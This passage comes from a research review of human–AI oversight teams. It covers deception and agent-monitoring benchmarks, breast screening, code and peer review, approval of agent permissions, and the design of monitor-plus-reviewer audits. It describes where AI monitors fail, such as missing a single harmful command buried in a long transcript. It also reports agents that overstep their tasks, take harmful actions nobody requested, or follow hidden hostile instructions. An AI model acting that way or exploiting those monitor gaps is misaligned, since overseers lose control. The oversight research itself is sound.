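| Difference Awareness | 120 | Answers to questions about bias and fairness |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an agent is behaving suspiciously |

The 416 reviewers again came from Prolific, and a majority vote of three people counted as the human answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers accepted a dataset only if a model scored below 70% on a sample of it. This excluded several monitoring tasks that AI does well, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, where the model scored 95.8%. The results therefore describe tasks that are hard for AI, and the opportunity to gain from combining people and AI may be much smaller on ordinary monitoring work.

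Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5% (the override risk). Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would give 78.0% accuracy (the oracle ceiling). On the test items, perfect routing between a model and people would reach 78–79%, compared with 74.9% between Sonnet and Gemini, because the two models' errors correlate more strongly with each other (0.60) than with people's (0.41). People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although people were less accurate overall.

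Some of the disagreements between people and Sonnet followed a clear pattern. On SafeAgentBench tasks that named specific objects and actions, people rightly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and wrongly refused 15 safe ones that it accepted. If either judge could refuse a task, the team would get 33 more of these right than Sonnet alone. In reports by a trading agent on Liars' Bench, people cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had flagged, and missed 4 deceptive ones that it had caught. If both judges had to flag a message, the team would get 27 more right than Sonnet alone, though the 4 extra misses might matter more than the 31 false alarms avoided. Neither rule needs a confidence score, but both were chosen after seeing the results, so they would have to be tested on new cases.

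Some of the opportunity might not require people. Each CulturalBench question has four statements, and in 93% of the questions exactly one is true. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions where Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, about a fifth of the opportunity in the whole study. Telling Sonnet that most questions have only one true statement might correct many of those errors.

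### Fewer corrections from assisted reviewers

Shi and colleagues adapted both forms of assistance from the previous study. In top-N assistance, reviewers saw up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. In the new version of subtask delegation, Gemini had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which reviewers could edit, and left the others blank.

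| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet's) or 36.2% (Gemini's) |
| Top-N from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtask delegation with Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. With top-N assistance, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the oracle ceiling from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

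Listing the answers in random order and hiding the confidence scores didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, reviewers who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on AttuneBench. In one case, an assistant gave advice that assumed the user was a man, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted reviewers called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the argument for that verdict, but two of the three assisted reviewers chose its other suggestion, that the message was truthful.

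With subtask delegation, reviewers had little left to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly checked its answers.

These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the changes. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show random assignment. Xu and colleagues also recruited separate groups for each form of assistance. Still, the assisted reviewers did better on items the model had right and worse on items it had wrong, as one would expect if the AI influenced them. If they were only less capable reviewers, one would expect them to do worse on both.

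The two forms of assistance also can't be compared, because each used a different model. The assistants had no web search, but the models scored as "AI alone" had it on FACTS Search and CulturalBench, and unassisted people may have used it too. This difference in access could explain why top-N assistance reduced accuracy on FACTS Search by 26 points.

Two data-handling errors also distorted the comparison until the researchers corrected them. The data mistakenly included some unassisted answers from an earlier collection, so unassisted majority votes on FACTS Search combined about seven answers per question instead of three. This made the unassisted group look more accurate than it was. On CulturalBench, the software rejected 26% of unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none of those given with subtask delegation. This accounted for most of delegation's apparent benefit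 on that dataset.

### Routing on the safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, the team scored an average of 0.3 points below its better member.

That average counts small datasets about as heavily as large ones. The results were slightly better when all 3,163 test items were pooled. Sonnet alone was right on 67.0% of them, and choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people by how consistently each gave the same answer raised accuracy to 67.9%. This gain of 0.9 points is statistically detectable but less than a tenth of what perfect routing would add. Unlike the comparisons of assistance, this one doesn't depend on how the researchers assigned reviewers, because it uses the same recorded answers throughout.

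Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for Gemini. But people did not always do better than the model when its confidence was low. When Sonnet's five answers to a question weren't nearly unanimous, people won most of the disagreements on CulturalBench (33 to 17), while Sonnet won most on the reasoning questions (17 to 11).

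Some rules rarely consulted people, and one never did. A rule for Gemini consulted them on only 54 of the 3,163 items and made 15 of the 418 available corrections. On unsafe SafeAgentBench tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people answered correctly, so a rule based on consistency did not correct those errors.

More complex methods did no better overall. The researchers trained several confidence estimators on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, including some that read its internal activity. None consistently beat the better of Qwen and the reviewers.

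### Why only one study found a clear gain

The best comparison uses unassisted people in all three studies, with all test items counted equally.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Gain over the AI | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

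People's lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between people and the AI was smallest in the safety study. Choosing the threshold on the test data may have inflated the result in Jain and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation either. The later studies also tried choosing thresholds or rules on the test data, and still found a gain of at most 0.6 points in one and an average loss in the other.

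A more direct cause is how well confidence identified the cases where people could help. In Jain and colleagues, the least confident 15% of cases contained about 47% of the monitor's errors, and people were 11 points more accurate than the monitor on them. In Xu and colleagues, the 13% of test items with low confidence contained only about 26% of the model's errors, and people were slightly less accurate than the model on them, so sending all of them to people would have made the team worse. The safety study had many cases where people could have helped, but its routing rules missed most of them.

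It is uncertain why confidence worked better in the first study. Its monitor was trained specifically for a single task, and the monitor's confidence came from about 33 usable runs per sentence, compared with five in the safety study. Mixing tasks may also make a single threshold harder to set, but that can't be the only problem, because Xu and colleagues set separate thresholds for most of their datasets and still gained almost nothing. The first study also combined more human answers per case, which made its majority votes more accurate.

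The type of task may matter too. In the later studies, some of the clearest gains also came on factual questions that people could look up. Routing raised accuracy on these by 1.7 points in Xu and colleagues, though that was only three questions, and by about 4–5 points for Sonnet in Shi and colleagues. It did little for Gemini, which was already right on 89% of them. A web search can give reviewers information that the model missed, which a deception transcript usually can't. To test this explanation, researchers would need to change only the task and keep the model, the reviewers and the number of answers per case the same.

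## Results from AI-assisted review in medicine, software and science

Hospitals, software companies and scientific conferences have people and AI review real work together. Most studies compare these teams with people working alone, which can show augmentation. Only a few also measure the AI alone, which is necessary to test for complementarity.

### Breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could select which mammograms need both readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

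In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1–9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, Lund University reports. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. The table combines figures from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and HealthDay (2026).

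| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

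Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, almost entirely because about 90% of examinations were routed to one reader instead of two. As a result, 100 examinations took about 110 readings instead of 200.

The sensitivity figures count only cancers that were eventually found. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the known total was about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. The standard group therefore probably had about one more undetected cancer per 1,000 women than the AI group. Some of these might never have caused harm, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers found with AI were small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful.

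MASAI can't show complementarity because no group had AI alone. It also both changed the number of readers and gave them AI marks, so it can't separate the effects of routing and assistance. A Korean study comes closer to isolating assistance because a single radiologist read each mammogram, with or without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in this study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it.

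Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did measure how AI performed alone. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when no radiologist had flagged it. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist and AI together therefore found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone. But because either could flag a case, using both could also raise more false alarms. To establish complementarity, the researchers would also have to show that the extra cancers found were worth any extra false alarms.

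In all these trials, a radiologist still read every examination. A programme could save more time by letting the AI clear normal cases on its own and sending only uncertain ones to radiologists, a division that the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supported. In past Norwegian screening data, the software version that MASAI used gave less than its top score to 12.9% of the cancers that radiologists had found, and a newer version did so for 6.5%. Radiologists would never have seen those cancers if the AI had cleared every examination below the top score. Letting the AI clear only the lowest scores would miss fewer cancers but save less time.

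The same data suggest that the AI could correct radiologists too. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings in women whom radiologists had cleared. But a top score is far from a diagnosis, since about a tenth of all examinations in MASAI received one.

Programmes outside trials report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and radiologists called back about the same share of women in both groups. The study didn't assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

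### CriticGPT and the value of filtering

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's CriticGPT study, compared human reviewers, an AI critic and the two together. The critic was a GPT-4 model trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

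Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into some of the test code and described them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors reviewing the code, who wrote fewer comments and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular code library.

The researchers tested contractors paired with the critic on naturally occurring errors that someone had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The contractors started with the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Raters who didn't know the source of each review judged whether it covered the serious problems and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

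| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT | Higher | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | Between the two |

The contractors added nothing to the critic if only missed bugs matter, but the result is closer to complementarity if false complaints matter too. The researchers could make the critic produce longer lists, which included more real problems but also more invented ones. At a given rate of false complaints, a contractor and the critic together covered more serious problems than the critic could alone.

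The contractors helped mainly by filtering the critic's comments. They often deleted comments but added their own less often. The mammogram readers described earlier were also better at rejecting the AI's false alarms than at finding cancers it had missed.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When contractors reviewed answers the critic had flagged, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem it identified substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person gave flawless-rated answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only flagged answers.

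AI comments can also narrow what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code alone or starting from an AI-written review. Those who started from an AI review adopted 89% of the issues it raised but concentrated on the places it had highlighted. The AI reviews did not save time and did little to help developers find severe problems.

### Reviewing code in use

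Developers now use AI reviewers on whole software projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks every pull request, or proposed set of changes, at OpenAI. It comments on the changes before they are merged into the project, and the developer who submitted them decides whether to act on the comments.

OpenAI made this reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making only if

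P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Commenting is worthwhile if the comment has more than about a 15% chance of being correct. Commenting on a spelling mistake is never worthwhile if fixing it would save only 5 minutes.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the figure was 46%. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code than in Codex's code. But the test included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it can't measure how many bugs both AI reviewers missed, or how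 many a person would have caught.

Open-source projects appear to find AI suggestions less useful than those from people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. More than 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or code improvements, while people also asked about the author's intentions, discussed testing and shared knowledge. People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

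The 16.6% and OpenAI's 52.7% measure different things, because OpenAI counted any code change that addressed a comment, while Zhong and colleagues counted adopted code suggestions. OpenAI also tuned its reviewer to comment sparingly. Neither figure measures accuracy, because programmers can ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one, and they may take a colleague's suggestion more seriously than an AI's.

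The largest gap between people and AI appears in reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents in a project. A mistake in one of these files can affect everything the agent does there. In one case, a rule required the agent to use a version of the programming language Go that didn't exist yet. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected and validated 1,962 concerns that people had raised about such files. Three AI reviewers, including Codex and Claude Code, raised only 1.3–3.9% of these concerns. They tended to miss incorrect facts, unnecessary rules and outdated content.

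This suggests a large opportunity for human reviewers, but the test has limits. It started from concerns that people had raised, so it can't show what AI found and people missed. The researchers also turned off web access to stop the AI systems from finding the original reviews, which made it harder for the systems to check whether a fact was current. A second person might also have raised only a small share of the first person's concerns. In practice, more than 70% of the changes in the study received no substantive review from anyone.

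In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed their review criteria when code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more looked for style and consistency problems, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. A reviewer's trust in AI may therefore determine which errors they miss.

Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily relieve human ones. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. But teams with the most work may be the most likely to adopt AI, which could hide a benefit.

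### AI feedback and AI reviews at conferences

Computer science conferences ask researchers to review submitted papers, and senior committee members use the reviews to decide which papers to accept. At the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI checked the reviews instead of the papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback on vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

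Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected to receive it. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But those cases came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the feedback, so the 89% doesn't measure the average effect of offering feedback.

Better-written reviews did not clearly change decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. Given the number of papers, the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to an increase of about 3 percentage points. A change in acceptance rates also would not show that decisions had become more accurate, because nobody knows which papers the conference should have accepted.

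The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

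Committee members saw different strengths in people and AI. About 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and the conference could not measure the effect on decisions because every paper received an AI review, which left no comparison group.

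The ICML 2026 conference ran a randomised trial of two rules on AI use in peer review. One banned language models, while the more permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to evaluate papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no difference in scores or decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive rule. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and committee members rated them slightly higher, but the difference in ratings disappeared in a second test that compared reviews of the same paper.

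Many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial measured the effect of the policies, not of AI use. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive rule. The difference was much smaller when measured with a program that detects AI-written text. In the second test, the program classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban and 35.4% of those under the permissive rule as human-written.

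The limit on how much AI use could have affected scores depends on which measure of AI use is correct. The second test could rule out an effect of the policy larger than about 0.07 points on the six-point scale. If the policy changed AI use in 69% of reviews, the survey estimate, AI use could have shifted the affected scores by at most about 0.1 points on average. If it changed AI use in only 13%, the detector estimate, the average shift could have been as large as half a point. NeurIPS, another conference, has designed a trial that records reviewers' exchanges with the AI, which should reduce this uncertainty.

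Other evidence suggests that AI and human reviewers judge papers differently. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human reviewers' scores (0.15). Human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but this is weak evidence that they are more accurate, because committee members normally see the human scores when they decide. In the same study, an automated rewrite costing about 25 cents could raise a paper's AI score without improving the science.

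AI can also check evidence that human reviewers could examine but usually don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that the problem the AI found there would undermine the paper's core data if it was real.

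### Approving what agents do

Coding agents often have to ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

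A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request and rejects 2.9% of the safe ones approves 97% of requests, the same as a reviewer who catches none and rejects 3% of the safe ones. But if 10% of requests were dangerous, a reviewer who approved 97% could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

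The rejected plans are also inconclusive. They show that users are willing to say no, but a user may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

OpenAI's figures show that a reviewer can approve almost every request and still check carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an AI monitor that replaces the user's approval when an agent wants to act outside a restricted environment. The monitor approves 99.1% of these requests, more than Anthropic's users do. But in artificial tests, it blocked 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task in a dangerous way, and 99.3% of those with hidden instructions meant to make the agent run hostile code or leak data. OpenAI didn't report how well people would do on the same cases.

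Anthropic compared people with its AI monitor, called auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements of each kind, and the other numbers can be calculated from these.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
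|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. If either could block a command, together they would catch 89.6%. The testers would add little mainly because they missed so many commands. Their misses were only weakly correlated with auto mode's (φ ≈ 0.09), and if the errors had been independent, the testers would still have caught only about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses, instead of 6. The share of dangerous commands they caught also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

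One limitation is that Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. And because the experiment used only dangerous commands, it can't show which judge raises fewer false alarms.

Its data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that a safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and the safety system may have flagged different kinds of sessions in each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

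### Why people's contribution varies

The table compares the conditions in which people worked. The last column matters because reviewers can't learn from mistakes that nobody discovers.

| Setting | Who decides | How common problems are | When mistakes become known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Radiologists | About 7–8 known cancers per 1,000 women | Often months or years later |
| Code review | The author or project maintainers | Common: OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex | Within minutes if a test fails, otherwise perhaps never |
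| Peer review | Senior committee members | Unknown, because reviewers disagree about what counts as a problem | Often years later, or never |
| Agents' permission requests | The user or an AI monitor | Rare: OpenAI's example has 7 denials in 10,000 actions | At once if files disappear, perhaps never if data leaks |

Rarity alone doesn't explain why the testers contributed so little. Cancer is also rare in screening, and radiologists learn about many of their misses only much later, yet a radiologist in ScreenTrustCAD found cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists are specialists focused on reading mammograms, and the CriticGPT contractors could spend nearly an hour on one answer, but Anthropic's testers had to judge commands in the middle of another task.

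## Choosing the structure of an oversight team

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day, 50 of them harmful. Its AI monitor misses 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 239 transcripts a day, 40 harmful and 199 harmless, and misses 10 harmful ones among the other 9,761. A flag automatically stops the agent unless a reviewer clears the transcript.

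The organisation's reviewers can read 300 transcripts a day. They miss 30% of harmful transcripts, whether or not the monitor catches them, and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

### Three uses of the reviewers' time

Checking all 239 flags takes most of the day and leaves time to read 61 of the transcripts that the monitor passed. Reviewers can pick those 61 at random or take them from the 5% of passed transcripts on which the monitor was least confident. The table is based on the assumption that this 5%, which is 488 transcripts, contains 5 of the 10 misses.

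| Use | Readings | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every flag and clear those that look harmless | 239 | Falls from 40 to 28 | Falls from 199 to about 10 |
| Read random passed transcripts | 61 | Rises by 0.04 a day (one every 23 days) | Rises by 3 |
| Read the least confident passed transcripts | 61 | Rises by 0.44 a day | Rises by 3 |

Checking flags is the only use of a reviewer that makes the organisation catch less harm, because the reviewer can overturn the monitor's correct flags. It removes 189 false alarms but loses 12 harmful transcripts, so it is still worthwhile if one miss does less damage than about 16 false alarms. That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

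| Situation | Harmful transcripts lost a day | False alarms removed a day | Checking pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | 189 | 16 false alarms |
| Reviewers miss only 10% | 4 | 189 | 47 false alarms |
| Only 5 transcripts a day are harmful | 1.2 | 190 | 158 false alarms |
| Two reviewers must agree to clear a flag | 2.5 | 122 | 50 false alarms |

In the last row, the second opinions use up all 300 readings, so reviewers can check only 163 flags and the other 76 stand without review. The row's figures also depend on the optimistic assumption that the two reviewers err independently.

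If a miss is worse than these limits, the organisation should let the flags stand and spend all 300 readings on low-confidence transcripts. It would then catch about 42 harmful transcripts a day, but it would also raise more than 210 false alarms.

The advantage of reviewing low-confidence transcripts over random ones is their share of the misses divided by their share of the transcripts, here 50% / 5% = 10. If they contained 20% of the misses, the advantage would be 4. If the monitor's confidence identified its errors no better than chance, as on Xu and colleagues' deception transcripts, the advantage would disappear and the organisation should choose transcripts at random.

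Reviewers also find fewer of the monitor's misses when their errors correlate with the monitor's. With φ = 0.3, the joint-miss formula implies that they catch about 43% of those misses instead of 70%, and that they find 0.27 a day by reading low-confidence cases. But they also wrongly clear 9 flagged harmful cases instead of 12, so checking flags does slightly less damage.

Large developers can't have people read every transcript their monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. If the organisation in the example read the same share of its transcripts, its reviewers would read one every 100 to 200 days.

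### Auditing transcripts the monitor passed

A poor monitor can look good if people review only what it flags. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a small language model to label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so a check of its flags would have suggested that it worked well. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught, because better-paid jobs had longer advertisements that mentioned remote work only once. A monitor could similarly miss a harmful command that appears once in a long transcript.

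Reviewers can find the monitor's confident misses only by reading a random sample of the cases it was confident about, and this is slow. In the example, reviewers who read 61 random cases a day would find about 16 misses in a year, which would put the monitor's miss rate between about 12% and 29%.

Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged records and reading more of those where misses are likely. In the example, reviewers could read 30 of the 488 low-confidence transcripts and a random 31 of the other 9,273. They would find a miss every four or five days, about five times as often as if they read 61 transcripts at random. To estimate the total number of misses, the organisation has to weight each one found. A miss from the low-confidence group represents about 16 transcripts (488/30), and one from the rest represents about 299 (9,273/31).

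The weighted estimate is about as precise as the one from 61 random readings. Reading half as many confident transcripts makes that part of the estimate less certain, but reading ten times as many low-confidence ones nearly removes the uncertainty in the other part. Without the weights, the estimate would be wrong. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a training method that sends all flagged answers and a random share of the others to a judge, and likewise warns that the judged answers are not a representative sample.

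Someone also has to confirm what the auditors find. At a 5% false-alarm rate, auditors would wrongly flag about 3 of the 61 random transcripts every day, or about 70 false alarms for each real miss in the sample. If nobody checked those flags, the team would conclude that the monitor misses nearly 500 harmful transcripts a day instead of 10.

Auditors should work without seeing the monitor's verdict. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a small check in which a person reviewed 30 transcripts without knowing the verdicts AI judges had already given. The sample deliberately included borderline cases. One disagreement was the person's mistake, because the rule covered any file edit and the person had ignored edits that didn't change working code. Anyone who assumed that human verdicts were always correct would have counted this as the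 AI judge's error.

### The order of design steps

An organisation needs to know where its own monitor and reviewers make mistakes before it can make these choices. The order of the steps below is based on reasoning alone, since each step uses a result from the one before it. The evidence for the individual steps varies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List the types of failure | Studies in which error rates differ by type |
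| 2. Have reviewers and the monitor judge the same transcripts separately | Experiments in which seeing the AI's answer changed people's errors |
| 3. Compute opportunity and override risk for each type | Arithmetic |
| 4. Assign cases | Experiments with mixed results |
| 5. Decide who may overrule whom | Arithmetic and medical studies |
| 6. Measure again after each model change | Studies in which models fail differently; the timing rests on reasoning alone |

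An AI system's average error rate can hide large differences between types of output. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), judges checked the complaints that AI systems made about scientific papers. Of the mathematical complaints, 30% were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, but only 3% of general complaints were false. A person who checked a random mix would waste much of their time on general complaints, which are nearly always right.

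It also helps to record why the monitor failed. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing online content, sorts the misses found in its audits by cause. A badly calibrated score needs a new threshold, a failure to recognise something needs a better model, and an ambiguous policy needs clearer rules. Adding a reviewer may help with a recognition failure but won't clarify an ambiguous policy.

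Separate verdicts then show where reviewers help. Suppose the organisation tests 100 transcripts of each of two types.

| Type | Only the reviewer right (opportunity) | Only the monitor right (override risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible social manipulation | 20 | 8 |
| Possible technical attack | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 33 |

The team would get 12 more cases right than the monitor alone if the reviewer decided only the cases of possible social manipulation, but 8 fewer if the reviewer decided every case. Dividing the cases by type works only if someone can tell the types apart before knowing the right verdict, for example because one type comes from customer chats and the other from coding sessions. It may also fail on new tasks, as routing by such patterns did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

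Which cases reviewers should get depends on what they are shown. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that chooses three things together: whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It aims to minimise errors plus the cost of the person's time. The method learns from past data how people respond to different displays, so it can recalculate the best policy without retraining when their time becomes more expensive. It matched or outperformed the alternatives in tests that included simulated answers and radiologists' recorded decisions.

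Reviewers may not mind if an AI assigns their cases. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew the AI was delegating.

The counts for each type should determine who can overrule whom. In the example, reviewers could flag any transcript the monitor passed but clear its flags only for possible social manipulation. The organisation must also decide whether a reviewer can change a verdict on which they and the monitor independently agreed. In the seven medical studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues, the effect of banning such changes would have depended on who was more accurate. A ban would have helped in the four studies where the AI was, because doctors abandoned 74 correct answers that they and the AI had shared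 and corrected only 9 shared errors. It would have hurt in the three where the doctors were, because they abandoned 204 shared correct answers but corrected 307 shared errors.

A new monitor makes the old counts unreliable. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for kinds of school mathematics problem on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, accounting for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11%. If reviewers judged the test transcripts without seeing the old monitor's verdicts, the organisation can reuse their judgements by running the new monitor on the same transcripts and comparing its verdicts with theirs. Testing a new agent takes more work because it may fail in new ways, so reviewers need to judge new transcripts.

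### Choosing reviewers for the monitor's blind spots

A less accurate reviewer can be more useful if they catch more of the monitor's misses. In an audit of transcripts the monitor passed, a reviewer who is right on 70% of all transcripts and catches 5 in 10 of the monitor's misses adds more than one who is right on 80% but catches only 1 in 10, provided their false-alarm rates are similar.

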